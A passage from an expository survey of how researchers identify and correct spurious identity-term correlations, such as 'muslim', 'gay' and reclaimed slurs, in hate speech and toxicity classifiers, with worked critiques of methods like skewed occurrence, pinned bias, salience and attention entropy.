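To correct the bias, they asked the language model GPT-3 to write harmless sentences containing each identity word and to paraphrase hateful texts without the spurious patterns. They kept a sentence only if most of the classifiers trained on the different datasets labelled it harmless. This filter probably removed some of the most useful sentences, the harmless ones that biased classifiers flagged. They added the remaining 250 to 1,072 sentences per dataset to the training data. The table compares this method with masking and removal. The challenge set consists of 150 sentences about Muslims, women, LGBT people, people of colour and Jews.

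| Training | Average F1, nine datasets | F1, challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, each dataset separately | 75.3 | not reported |
| BERT, all nine datasets together | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| same, spurious words masked | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| same, spurious words removed | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| same, GPT-3 sentences added | 86.4 | 88.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training on all nine datasets together, a step that doesn't involve choosing words. Adding the GPT-3 sentences raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but about two-thirds of that came from one small dataset, ETHOS, where the score rose from 76.4 to 90.8. Removing the spurious words alone raised the ETHOS score to 89.7. The GPT-3 sentences slightly lowered the score on two of the nine datasets.

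The advantage on the challenge set is larger but harder to trust. GPT-3 also wrote the harmless sentences in that set, so a classifier trained on GPT-3's harmless sentences about Jews and Muslims was tested on material very similar to its training data. Zhang and colleagues also report no false positive rates. Their most direct evidence about bias comes from four harmless sentences that the uncorrected classifier had flagged. Masking the identity word in these sentences changed the classifier's predicted probability by 0.76 on average before the correction and 0.04 after it.

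### Is every link between a word and a label spurious?

Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators decided what was spurious by judgement. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no such judgement is needed, because in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and would not decide on that word alone. In an ideal dataset with two labels, therefore, each label would be equally likely for texts containing any given word:

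p(y | w) = 1/2

Human habits push real datasets away from this balance. If the people collecting the data reject a share r of the harmless texts that contain a word and draw again, the toxic share of texts with that word rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if they reject half. Collecting more data in the same way makes the skew easier to detect but does not reduce it.

To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test, where p̂ is the word's observed toxic share, p₀ the expected share and n the number of occurrences:

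z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Unlike PMI, this score accounts for the amount of evidence. In the invented dataset used earlier to compare PMI and LMI, where 10% of word occurrences are in toxic comments, "you" and "muslim" both get a z of 14.1. With 28,000 words to test, Gardner and colleagues' strict criterion would require a z of about 5, so both words pass easily. The test can show that a correlation is real, but it would count a slur as an artifact along with "muslim" and "you".

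Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations differ. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The "pizza" correlation is also more fragile, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine ones who use "amazing" as a criticism.

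Eisenstein then uses a small artificial grammar to show that whether a word correlates with a label does not establish whether the label depends on that word. "Pizza" correlates with a label that does not depend on it. If writers negated half of their adjectives, "delicious" would be as common in negative reviews as in positive ones and so would not correlate with sentiment, yet changing the adjective would still change the sentiment. Since almost every word correlates with some label, Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful.

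Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add a practical objection to removing every correlation. Balancing single words is not enough, because a classifier can still learn from pairs such as "not good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that a reader needs default meanings when there is little context, and a classifier cannot learn these from a dataset without correlations.

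The two sides partly agree. Gardner and colleagues concede that exploiting the word "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, and object to it only as a test of whether a machine understands language. A website that moderates comments also wants accurate classification. Most researchers don't rely on a formal definition of a spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not something a person would use, or caused harm.

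### "Muslim", a slur and a reclaimed slur

Gardner and colleagues treat any correlation between "muslim" and hate as spurious. Under Eisenstein's test, the answer depends on which word replaces "muslim". "Muslims should be driven out of this town" stays hateful if "Christians" replaces "Muslims", but not if "rats" does. The label therefore depends on whether the sentence names a group, not on which group it names, at least where hate speech means an attack on a protected group.

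*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two terms that help with this separation. A word is necessary for a label if replacing it with another word that fits the sentence would probably change the label. It is sufficient if adding it to a text with a different label would probably produce the label. A film director's name in a review is neither. "Not" is often necessary for deciding that one sentence contradicts another, but it is never sufficient. "Muslim" is similar to "not" in many hateful sentences, because removing it may remove the hate, but adding it to a harmless sentence rarely makes that sentence hateful.

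This would explain why masking identity words lowered F1 somewhat for Ramponi and Tonelli, and why deleting them made Kennedy's classifier miss more hateful posts. In experiments on sentence pairs, Joshi and colleagues likewise found that erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. "Muslim" is spurious in that it should never decide the label, but a classifier that cannot use the word at all will miss some hate speech.

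Eisenstein's definition handles ordinary slurs more easily than Gardner's. Replacing a slur with the neutral name of the same group often makes a hostile sentence harmless, so the label depends on the word and a classifier should use it. Gardner's definition would require half of the texts containing the slur to be harmless. Such a dataset could be a good test of understanding, but it would poorly represent what moderators see. In Zhou's test set, about 97% of the tweets with possibly offensive names were toxic. Harmless uses of slurs still matter, however. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that the language model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 test cases that quote hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still counted the derogatory words against the text.

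A sentence containing a reclaimed slur can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. Replacing or counting the word doesn't show which it is. Researchers also disagree on how to classify such words. Zhou and colleagues list "queer" among possibly offensive names. Ramponi and Tonelli define reclaimed slurs as authentic, but their annotators put "queer" among the spurious identity tokens, so their masking hides it. Annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) had to make finer distinctions, such as whether a writer uses the slur with pride, discusses its origin or defends someone against it.

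Treating these words as plain signs of abuse leads classifiers to flag harmless text. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, contains only harmless examples, yet two toxicity classifiers flagged 7.8% and 31.2% of them, and gave the highest scores to those with reclaimed slurs. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the language model GLM had a false positive rate of 10.4% on statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. The rates differed largely because the test includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. These slurs accounted for eight of the 13 false positives on statements about Black people.

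If a word's meaning depends on who says it, a classifier could take the speaker into account. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author is likely to be LGBTQ+, and combines that estimate with a hate speech model. On Italian and Spanish tweets, it did about as well as a BERT-based model without that information.

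## Finding words from skewed counts and single-word predictions

Badjatiya and colleagues proposed two methods for finding bias-sensitive words automatically, so that people don't have to think of words such as "nerd" in advance. Skewed occurrence uses word counts in a labelled dataset, and skewed prediction uses a trained classifier's scores for single words.

Skewed occurrence has three steps:

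1. Discard words below a minimum frequency.
2. Keep a word only if it appears in more hateful comments than neutral ones.
3. Sort the remaining words by the number of comments that contain them.

Repeating a word within one comment does not raise its total, because the method counts comments.

Skewed prediction gives the classifier a single word as if it were a whole comment. The word w goes on the list if

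p(hateful | w) ≥ τ

where the threshold τ is usually close to 0.5 for a classifier with two labels. "Muslims", which scored 0.81 on its own, passes easily.

The maker of a new dataset can look for skewed occurrence before training anything, because this method requires labelled comments but no classifier. Testing for skewed prediction requires only access to a classifier, so the researchers could run 400,000 words through Perspective without seeing Jigsaw's training data. This method can even test words that never appeared in the training data. But the classifier has to stay available, so nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective scan once Jigsaw closes the service.

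Garg and colleagues call these methods "unsupervised", which usually means learning without labels. Here it can only mean that nobody supplies a starting list of words. Skewed occurrence compares hateful with neutral comments, so people must have labelled them first. Skewed prediction relies on labels indirectly, through a classifier trained on them. Both methods can also return slurs. Badjatiya and colleagues suggest removing these with a dictionary of abusive words, which is itself a word list. Dixon and colleagues use "unsupervised" differently, to describe adding Wikipedia passages that they assumed were harmless instead of having people label them all.

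### Over-represented words that the counts discard

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic, and a word appears in 200 comments, 80 of them toxic. The word occurs in 8% of toxic comments, four times its 2% rate across all comments. Skewed occurrence still discards it, because more harmless comments (120) than toxic ones (80) contain it.

The rule compares raw numbers of comments, so a word passes only if more than half of the comments containing it are toxic. Dividing by the toxic share of the whole dataset gives the over-representation that a word needs:

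p(toxic | w) / p(toxic) > 1 / (2 × p(toxic))

If 10% of comments are toxic, a word must be more than five times over-represented in toxic comments to be identified. The rarer toxic comments are in a dataset, the more over-represented a word must be.

Real identity terms fail this test too. For five of Dixon's terms, the table shows the estimated number of the 127,820 Wikipedia comments that contained each term, assuming 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the test sample.

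| Term | Toxic comments containing it | Other comments containing it | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 368 | 271 | yes |
| homosexual | 98 | 158 | no |
| queer | 37 | 40 | too close to tell |
| muslim | 25 | 103 | no |
| bisexual | 1 | 37 | no |

The rule would miss "bisexual" and perhaps "queer", which appear to be the two terms with the highest false positive rates in the classifier that Dixon's team trained on these comments. The published percentages are rounded, so "queer" could fall on either side of the cutoff, and a minimum frequency might remove it before the rule is applied.

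There is some logic to requiring a majority. A classifier with nothing but the invented word to go on should estimate a 40% chance of toxicity, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it would call the comment harmless. But most comments contain many words. The invented word appears in 8% of toxic comments and about 1.3% of the others, so seeing it multiplies the odds of toxicity by six. If a comment contains two such words and a simple classifier treats them as independent evidence, the odds become

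(1/9) × 6 × 6 = 4

or an 80% chance of toxicity. The classifier would flag the comment, although neither word is on the list. Skewed prediction would miss both words for the same reason, if the classifier scored each at 0.40 on its own.

Comparing rates instead of raw counts would keep the word, since 8% is well above 1.3%. But it would also include every word that is even slightly more common in abuse, so the researcher would need another cut-off.

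The final sorting step does not account for how skewed a word is, so a word found in 600 comments, 51% of them toxic, ranks above one found in 500 comments, 95% of them toxic. Local mutual information can use the same counts, but it would rank the second word well above the first in a dataset where 10% of comments are toxic.

#### The same rule on Twitter data

The rule can have the opposite fault on Badjatiya's second dataset, which contains the same tweets that Mozafari's team reweighted. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) used a hate speech lexicon to collect these tweets, and annotators labelled each one hateful, offensive or neither.

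Hateful and offensive tweets together make up 83% of the data. If a researcher merges them into one abusive class, about 166 of every 200 tweets containing a word unrelated to abuse would be abusive, and the word would pass easily. A word with 110 abusive tweets out of 200 would also pass, although it appears in abuse less often than chance would predict. *HateCheck* (2020) instead counted offensive tweets as non-hateful. This leaves 5.8% of the data hateful, so a word would have to be almost nine times over-represented in hateful tweets to pass. The same rule can therefore accept nearly every word or almost none, depending on how the labels are merged.

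Davidson's team found tweets by searching for terms in a lexicon, so many of the abusive tweets include a slur or vulgar word that explains their label. Any ordinary word in the same tweet gets counted as hateful too.

The labels are not always right either. Workers labelled one tweet as hate speech although it objected to racism, calling for a boycott over the name "Redskins". Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed such tweets and reacted to single words. Skewed occurrence treats every label as correct, so a mistake like this adds to the hate speech count of each word in the tweet.

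### "Nerd", "basement", "gotta" and "jew"

The counts returned "nerd", "basement" and "donkey", and single-word predictions returned "gotta" and "jew". None of these five words is among the identity terms that Dixon's team tested, although "jewish" is.

An automatic search is useful because it can find words like "basement", which someone writing a list by hand would be unlikely to think of. The word doesn't name a group or insult anyone, and the search probably found it because people mock each other for living in their parents' basement. "Gotta" is even less likely to come to mind. It may have been found because people write informally when they quarrel on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where other comments tend to be more formal.

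"Nerd" is harder to classify. It can be a mild insult, so there is some reason for a classifier to associate it with abuse, but the classifier should not label "those guys are nerds" hateful because of it. A dictionary of slurs might not contain the word, and removing every insult from the list would hide the error the researchers found in Perspective. Someone still has to read the results and decide, as Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators did with words ranked by PMI.

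A hand-written list can include "bisexual" even if the word rarely appears in the dataset. Skewed occurrence misses words that people seldom use in abuse, and skewed prediction finds such words only if the classifier gives them a high score when each is scored alone.

### Measuring bias with single words

To compare the lists, Badjatiya and colleagues devised a family of measures called pinned bias. For a list T, each measure is the average distance between the words' scores and a reference value φ:

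PB = (1/|T|) × Σ |p(hateful | w) − φ|, summed over the words w in T

The three versions differ in φ. The mean version uses the list's average score, so it measures whether the classifier treats the words alike. The symmetric version uses 0.5. The asymmetric version uses 0.5 for words that score above 0.5 and the word's own score for the rest, so only scores above 0.5 add to the result.

Three invented lists of three words each show how much the choice matters.

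| Scores of the three words | Mean version | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The mean version gives a perfect score to a classifier that labels every word on the list hateful. The symmetric version penalises a classifier for predicting with high confidence that a word is harmless. The asymmetric version is the most useful of the three for false positives, although it ignores any bias that leaves a word's score below 0.5.

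Pinned bias is easy to calculate because it needs no test sentences, whereas pinned AUC needs a balanced set of them for each term. Garg and colleagues object that pinned bias applies the same threshold to every word, although the acceptable score varies from word to word. For example, a score of 0.5 may be reasonable for "nerd" but far too high for "muslim".

#### Do the discovered words show more bias?

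Badjatiya and colleagues used the asymmetric version to support their claim that the discovered words show more bias. On the Wikipedia data, its values were 0.0666 for skewed occurrence, 0.0505 for skewed prediction and 0.0144 for the hand-written list.

For skewed prediction, the comparison looks circular. The method selects words that score at least about 0.5 on their own, and the measure averages how far such single-word scores exceed 0.5. If the same classifier produces the scores for both, the discovered words will almost certainly score higher on the measure than a list chosen for other reasons.

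The published figures contain a surprise, however. Each list's average score can be worked out from two of the measures:

average score = 0.5 + 2 × (asymmetric score) − (symmetric score)

This gives about 0.49 for skewed occurrence, 0.41 for the hand-written list and 0.39 for skewed prediction. Words that all scored 0.5 or more could not average 0.39, so either the researchers set the threshold well below 0.5, or they tested a different version of the classifier from the one that chose the words. The second explanation would make the test less circular, but it would also mean that one version would not flag many of the words flagged by another.

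The averages also weaken the comparison with the hand-written list. On average, the classifier gave the hand-written list slightly higher hate scores than the skewed-prediction list. The skewed-prediction list got a higher asymmetric score because its hate scores were more spread out, with more or larger values above 0.5.

Skewed occurrence is the better justified method, since it selects words without using a classifier, and its list scored highest. But a high score does not necessarily indicate bias. These words appear mostly in hateful comments, so a classifier score of 0.6 for "nerd" may accurately reflect the data. A list of slurs would get an asymmetric score close to the maximum of 0.5, but it would not be the best list of bias-sensitive words. Harmless sentences containing the discovered words would make a better test, because any that the classifier flagged would be clear errors.

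### What a classifier does with a lone word

Skewed prediction and pinned bias both rely on the questionable assumption that a classifier's prediction for a word on its own shows how it treats that word in a sentence.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. People's accuracy on this task fell from 81% to 32% with the shortened questions. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour partly to overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data. They tested 2018 models that answered questions and compared sentences, so the result only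 suggests that toxicity classifiers might behave the same way.

Dixon's team found that toxic Wikipedia comments tend to be short, so a classifier that has learned this pattern may give almost any single word a high score. This explanation fits the results, as the hand-listed terms averaged 0.41 even though fewer than one comment in ten was toxic. The researchers' training method could also have raised the scores. Scoring a few hundred ordinary words like "table" and "Tuesday" would help separate the effect of an identity term from the effect of a one-word comment.

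The score a classifier gives a word on its own is a rough estimate of what Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) call sufficiency in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A word is sufficient if the classifier still labels a text containing it as hateful when the other words change. Balkır and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the other words, because deleting them can leave fragments that a classifier would not normally receive.

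They also measure necessity (whether changing the word changes the classifier's label), which skewed prediction leaves out. Suppose a classifier flags both "I hate women" and "I hate oranges" because of "hate". Skewed prediction would correctly show that "women" is not sufficient, but not that the label is the same regardless of who or what is being attacked.

*Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) later used a similar idea to correct classifiers. It treats a biased word's effect without context as misleading and its effect in combination with the context as useful, so it subtracts the first from the word's total effect. The word doesn't have to be hidden, but somebody still has to choose which words to correct for.

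### Replacing the discovered words

Badjatiya and colleagues then replaced the listed words in the training data with something more general. They tried grammatical tags such as "noun", tags for types of name, words with similar meanings, and broader terms from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. In another version, called centroid replacement, they used a dummy tag representing the average meaning of several words. They report that classifiers trained on the generalised text performed better on both datasets. However, overall accuracy depends mostly on comments that don't contain the listed words, so it is a poor measure of how the classifiers treat harmless comments that do.

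Centroid replacement scored 0.0000 on the mean version of pinned bias for the hand-written list because it gave the terms the same tag. With this version, the result would be the same even if the tag scored 0.9.

The asymmetric version is zero after such a replacement only if the shared tag scored 0.5 or less, so a low value is informative, but only about that one tag, even if the researchers calculate it from fifty words. Replacing words with WordNet terms causes a milder form of the same problem, because every word that shares a broader term also shares its score.

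Skewed occurrence could also give false reassurance if a researcher used it again after the replacement. "Muslim" would no longer appear in the data, so it could not be on the new list, even if the classifier still associated Muslims with abuse.

### Bias shift

Garg and colleagues compare bias to energy, which changes form but never disappears. They suspected that replacing bias-sensitive words would move the bias to the replacements. To test this, they replaced bias-sensitive words in the Waseem and Hovy tweets with broader terms from WordNet, following one of Badjatiya's schemes. They then trained BERTweet, a language model for tweets, on the original and the altered data.

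| Replacement | Original words, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|
| being | child, christian, driver, girl, man, muslim, prophet, slave, terrorist, woman |
| someone | civilian, comedian, feminist, god, liar |
| state | freedom, hate, hatred, slavery, truth, want |

The pinned bias of the original words fell from 0.027 to 0, while that of the replacements rose from 0.002 to 0.016. Badjatiya and colleagues had measured only the original words, so they could not have noticed such a shift. Garg and colleagues say that Dixon's correction likewise did not account for new biases it might introduce.

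The direction of the change supports the hypothesis, but its size is hard to judge. Garg and colleagues don't say which version of pinned bias they used. It was probably the asymmetric one, because the symmetric version would be zero only if every word scored exactly 0.5. Under the asymmetric version, an average of 0.016 over three words is a total excess of 0.048, so none of the replacements scored much above 0.55. The shift may also be larger than it looks, since a rise from 0.10 to 0.49 would not register.

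The comparison with energy fits these figures poorly. The 21 original words had a total excess of about 0.57 before the replacement, and the three new words had less than a tenth of that afterwards. Most of the measured bias disappeared, at least for words tested alone.

Even a small shift could matter, though, because "being" and "state" are common in harmless writing, often with other meanings, as in "she is being kind" or "state elections". A classifier with a slight bias against "being" could misclassify far more comments than one with a bias against "prophet". Counting false positives in ordinary tweets that contain the three replacements would test this directly.

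Garg and colleagues suggest correcting the new bias by adding tweets that contain the replacement words. A random tweet with "being" is much less likely to be toxic than one with "muslim", so harmless examples would be easier to collect. This might stop a classifier from associating "being" with toxicity, but it would not restore the information lost in the replacement. The altered training data uses one word for Muslims, women, terrorists and drivers, so the classifier cannot learn from the noun whether a tweet attacks a religious group or complains about traffic. The scheme also replaces "hate" and "freedom" with the same word, although Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators considered "hate" a real sign of abuse.

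## Finding words from how a trained classifier uses them

The score a classifier gives "gay" on its own may not reflect how much the word affects the score of a whole sentence. Researchers have therefore developed methods that run a trained classifier on whole texts and estimate how much it relies on each word. Most of these methods need access to the classifier's internal calculations, so they can't be used on commercial services.

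### Averaging a word's influence over many comments

An input salience method weights each word in a text by its contribution to the classifier's decision. Developers often read these weights one text at a time, which is slow and can mislead them if the text is unusual. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) instead averages the weights over a whole dataset.

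They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them toxic. A word's weight was the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction reacts to a tiny change in the word's numerical representation. They kept the five highest weights in each comment, set the others to zero and rescaled the result so that comments were comparable. A word's overall score was then

S(w) = (1/|D|) Σ s(w, x), summed over the comments x in D

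where D is the set of toxic training comments and s(w, x) is the word's weight in comment x. Comments without the word count as zero, so the score favours frequent words, much as LMI does. Ebert and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring words that occurred at least 20 times.

To check that the classifier relied on these words, they inserted each one at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments and measured the change in the predicted probability of toxicity. They also masked the words in toxic comments. For comparison, they did the same with 13 of Dixon's identity terms and the ten words with the highest PMI.

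| Words | Average rise when inserted | Average fall when masked |
|---|---|---|
| 13 identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 words with the highest PMI | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 10 words with the highest average salience | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Ebert and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not seem sensitive to the identity terms. But their average covers "heterosexual" and "white" as well as "gay" and "queer", and with a standard deviation of 0.08 across the 13 terms, a single term could have raised the probability by as much as 0.33. The same classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic.

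The ten salient words are all swear words or insults, such as "stupid" and "idiot". The method found words the classifier relies on, but the classifier should rely on most of them. The method probably found these words because it averages over toxic comments, where insults dominate. A researcher looking for bias-sensitive words could instead average over harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags.

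Ebert and colleagues came close to this method when they read 200 of the classifier's errors and found 28 that made no sense to them. For each one, they looked up training comments with similar salient words, which suggested an explanation in 22 cases. The classifier had flagged "dogs pee more than they poo", apparently because "pee" appears in abusive training comments. It had also flagged a harmless comment containing "ck", a fragment that is unlikely to be on a hand-written list but appears in the training data because people break up swear words with punctuation.

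Salience can also show which uses of a word a classifier already handles well. Among 487 test comments containing "gay", the researchers found groups of harmless comments in which "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" was also highly salient. They suggest choosing other contexts when adding harmless examples of "gay". This may be a weakness of Dixon's correction, since Wikipedia articles that mention gay people probably often use such words.

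### Comparing a word with neutral ones

In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) asked whether political scientists could use Perspective to measure incivility on television. People rated 219 excerpts from three programmes broadcast in February 2019. The raters found *PBS NewsHour* more civil than MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show*, but Perspective's average scores ranked the two in the opposite order.

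To find the words responsible, the researchers sampled 2,671 words from the transcripts, favouring those that contributed most to the differences between programmes. They put each word into five sentences, such as "We wrote ___ on the page" and "Did he say ___?", which should be inoffensive whatever word fills the blank. They also reviewed the words by hand and set aside 65 offensive ones.

Of the remaining words, 50 scored at least 0.5 in one or more sentences. These included "gay", "Muslim", "Jew" and "women", as well as "killed", "brain" and "Dick", which was always a person's name in these programmes. Jigsaw had already corrected Perspective for terms like "gay" and "Muslim" and checked the result with sentences like "I am a ___". The new sentences showed that the correction did not fully work for other wording.

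Words that never cause an error on their own can still distort an average over a whole programme. Hede and colleagues therefore built a reference set of 742 common, inoffensive words from passages that Perspective had scored below 0.15. In the five sentences, these words averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The researchers called a word a "sub-error trigger" if it stayed below 0.5 in every sentence but its average score was more than two standard deviations above the reference average:

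average score(w) > 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11

This produced 325 words, including "Black", "Catholic", "woman", "she", "you" and "toddler". A threshold of 0.5 would miss all of them, although a sentence containing several might well be flagged. At least one of these words occurred in 1,708 segments of the PBS programme but only 723 of MSNBC's, which may help explain why Perspective rated PBS as less civil.

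However, the cut-off is very low. The reference words came from passages that Perspective itself had scored as harmless, which probably made their average unusually low. The average for all 2,606 inoffensive words was 0.11, the same as the cut-off. The low cut-off may be why the list includes "eggs", "oxygen" and "p.m." Ranking words by how far they exceed the reference average would be more informative than a yes-or-no list.

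The sentences also mention a word more often than they use it, so a classifier's score for "I erased the word gay from the page" may be a poor guide to its score for "my gay brother is visiting". But the method needs only the classifier's scores, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial service.

### Words that draw on too little context

BERT builds a representation of each word by mixing in information from the rest of the text. Attention weights determine how much each of the other words contributes. If the representation of "girl" draws almost entirely on "girl" itself, the classifier may react to the word whatever the sentence says. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, measure this with entropy:

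Hᵢ = −Σ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ, summed over the words j in the text

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that word i gives to word j. In a four-word text, a word has an entropy of 1.39 if it spreads its attention evenly, and 0.59 if it gives 85% to itself and 5% to each of the others.

The researchers changed BERT's training to reward high entropy, by minimising

L = L′ − α Σ Hˡ, summed over BERT's layers l

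where L′ is the ordinary training error, Hˡ is the average entropy of the words in layer l, and α sets the strength of the reward. The reward applies to every word, so nobody has to choose which words to correct.

They compared this with Kennedy's penalty, which does need a list, on English tweets labelled for misogyny. They measured bias with template sentences containing 12 words for women. The table gives the average BPSN AUC, where a low value suggests false positives.

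| Training | BPSN AUC, templates | F1 for misogyny, real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary BERT | 0.67 | 70.2 |
| Kennedy's penalty | 0.77 | 60.5 |
| Kennedy's penalty, without "woman" and "women" | 0.67 | 43.7 |
| entropy reward | 0.75 | 70.8 |

Removing two of the 24 words on Kennedy's list eliminated nearly all of the improvement in bias. The entropy reward reduced bias almost as much as the full list, without making the classifier worse at finding misogyny. The reward helped less in other tests. On Dixon's template sentences, it raised BPSN AUC from 0.67 to 0.71 for a classifier trained on another set of tweets. With Italian tweets, BPSN AUC went from 0.48 to 0.49, so the classifier was no better than chance on the templates with or without the reward.

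#### The words it returns

Entropy can also produce a list. Attanasio and colleagues took BERT models trained in the ordinary way, averaged each word's entropy over the training texts and picked the ten words with the lowest averages, ignoring words found in 1% of texts or fewer. For the English misogyny data, these were "girls", "stupid", "shut", "trying" and six vulgar words. The Italian list included "bella" (beautiful) and "pezzo" (piece). The third list, from tweets about many groups, was mostly slurs, plus "shut" and "okay".

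The listed words include "trying" and "okay," which a hand-written list would miss. But they do not include "women" or "muslim," and many of them are real signs of abuse. Attanasio and colleagues warn that such lists may be incomplete and advise against building new models on them alone.

The ranking may also be flawed because entropy depends on text length. The published formula converts the attention weights into probabilities a second time, which flattens them. If the formula is applied as written, every word in a ten-token text gets an entropy between 2.23 and 2.30, and every word in a 20-token text gets one between 2.95 and 3.00. A word could then have a low average mainly because it occurs in short tweets, which seems likely for "shut". Dividing each entropy by the maximum for that text length would reduce the problem.

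### Comparing important words across datasets

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to separate spurious words from real signals automatically. They used reviews and biographies rather than toxicity data, but the same steps could be applied to toxic comments.

They first rank words by the attention that a BERT classifier gives them, weighted by its confidence in each prediction, and lower the scores of rare words. They then run the same classifier on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract:

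difference(w) = importance in dataset A − importance in dataset B

"Great" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, so its difference in importance is small. "Spielberg" matters only for films, so it stays on the list of suspect words. "Delicious" would also stay on a list for restaurants, although it is a real sign of a good review. The last step is meant to remove such words by replacing each suspect word with synonyms and taking it off the list if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. "Bread" stays on because replacing it with "loaf" in a negative review of a kitchen product changed the classifier's prediction to positive.

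Three annotators judged whether the resulting words were really spurious. The table shows the share they confirmed among the top 50.

| Reviews | Importance only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Each step helped or at least did no harm, but two-thirds of the words in the final list for films were still wrong. Kitchen products were easier because brand names such as "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart" filled the list.

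On toxicity data, the comparison would probably work for "football", which predicts abuse in the Waseem and Hovy tweets but not in most other collections. It would fail for "muslim" if the classifier relied on the word in both datasets, because the word would then look like a real signal. Zhang's relative spuriousness has the same weakness. Replacing a slur with the neutral name of the same group should change the prediction, but the synonym-replacement method would treat this change as a sign that the slur is spurious.

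Wang and colleagues also masked the spurious words in biographies of surgeons and physicians, where the classifier had learned to rely on gender. Masking them during training reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9. The gap shrank because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy for men fell only slightly.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares a word's nearest neighbours in the model's representations before and after training, and tests this method on sentiment and toxicity data. If "muslim" has insults as neighbours only after training, the classifier has probably learned to treat it like an insult.

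### What importance scores leave open

An importance score describes one trained classifier, and the choice of scoring method can greatly change the result. Ebert and colleagues showed this with film reviews, about 10% of which contained a rating, such as "4/10", that revealed the answer. They grouped the reviews by their most salient words to see whether these ratings would stand out. When they weighted words by the size of the gradient, 98% of the reviews in the best group contained a rating. When they used integrated gradients, another common method, on the same classifier and reviews, the figure was 13%, hardly better than picking reviews at random.

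Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got similar precision from attention (32%) and integrated gradients (34%) for film reviews. The choice of method therefore matters more for some tasks than for others. Changing the suspected words and running the classifier again, as Ebert and colleagues did, is a good check on any list.

Even an accurate score measures only how much the classifier relies on a word, not whether it should. "Idiot" and "gay" could have the same score, and a person would still have to decide that only "gay" belongs on a list of bias-sensitive words.

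Scores for single words can also hide how words interact. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier trained on Civil Comments. To reduce bias, its developer had trained it to predict identities as well as toxicity. The researchers wrote sets of short sentences such as "They are terrible" and calculated the average internal representation of each set. They then measured how often a random tweet's toxicity score would rise if the tweet's representation moved slightly towards a set's average.

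When the subject was "they", very negative adjectives raised the score for 87% of tweets, while neutral and positive adjectives raised it for none. When the subject was "gay people", "Black people" or "Muslims", even very positive adjectives such as "wonderful" tended to raise the score. For "disabled people", even negative adjectives had no effect on the score. So after a correction for identity bias, the classifier still treated praise of some groups as a sign of toxicity. The researchers had to choose the groups in advance and tested only one type of sentence.

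### Identity terms in current moderation models

A 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. As one would expect from systems that depend on identity terms, the services flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed coded hate speech, as expected when no group is named, especially if it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

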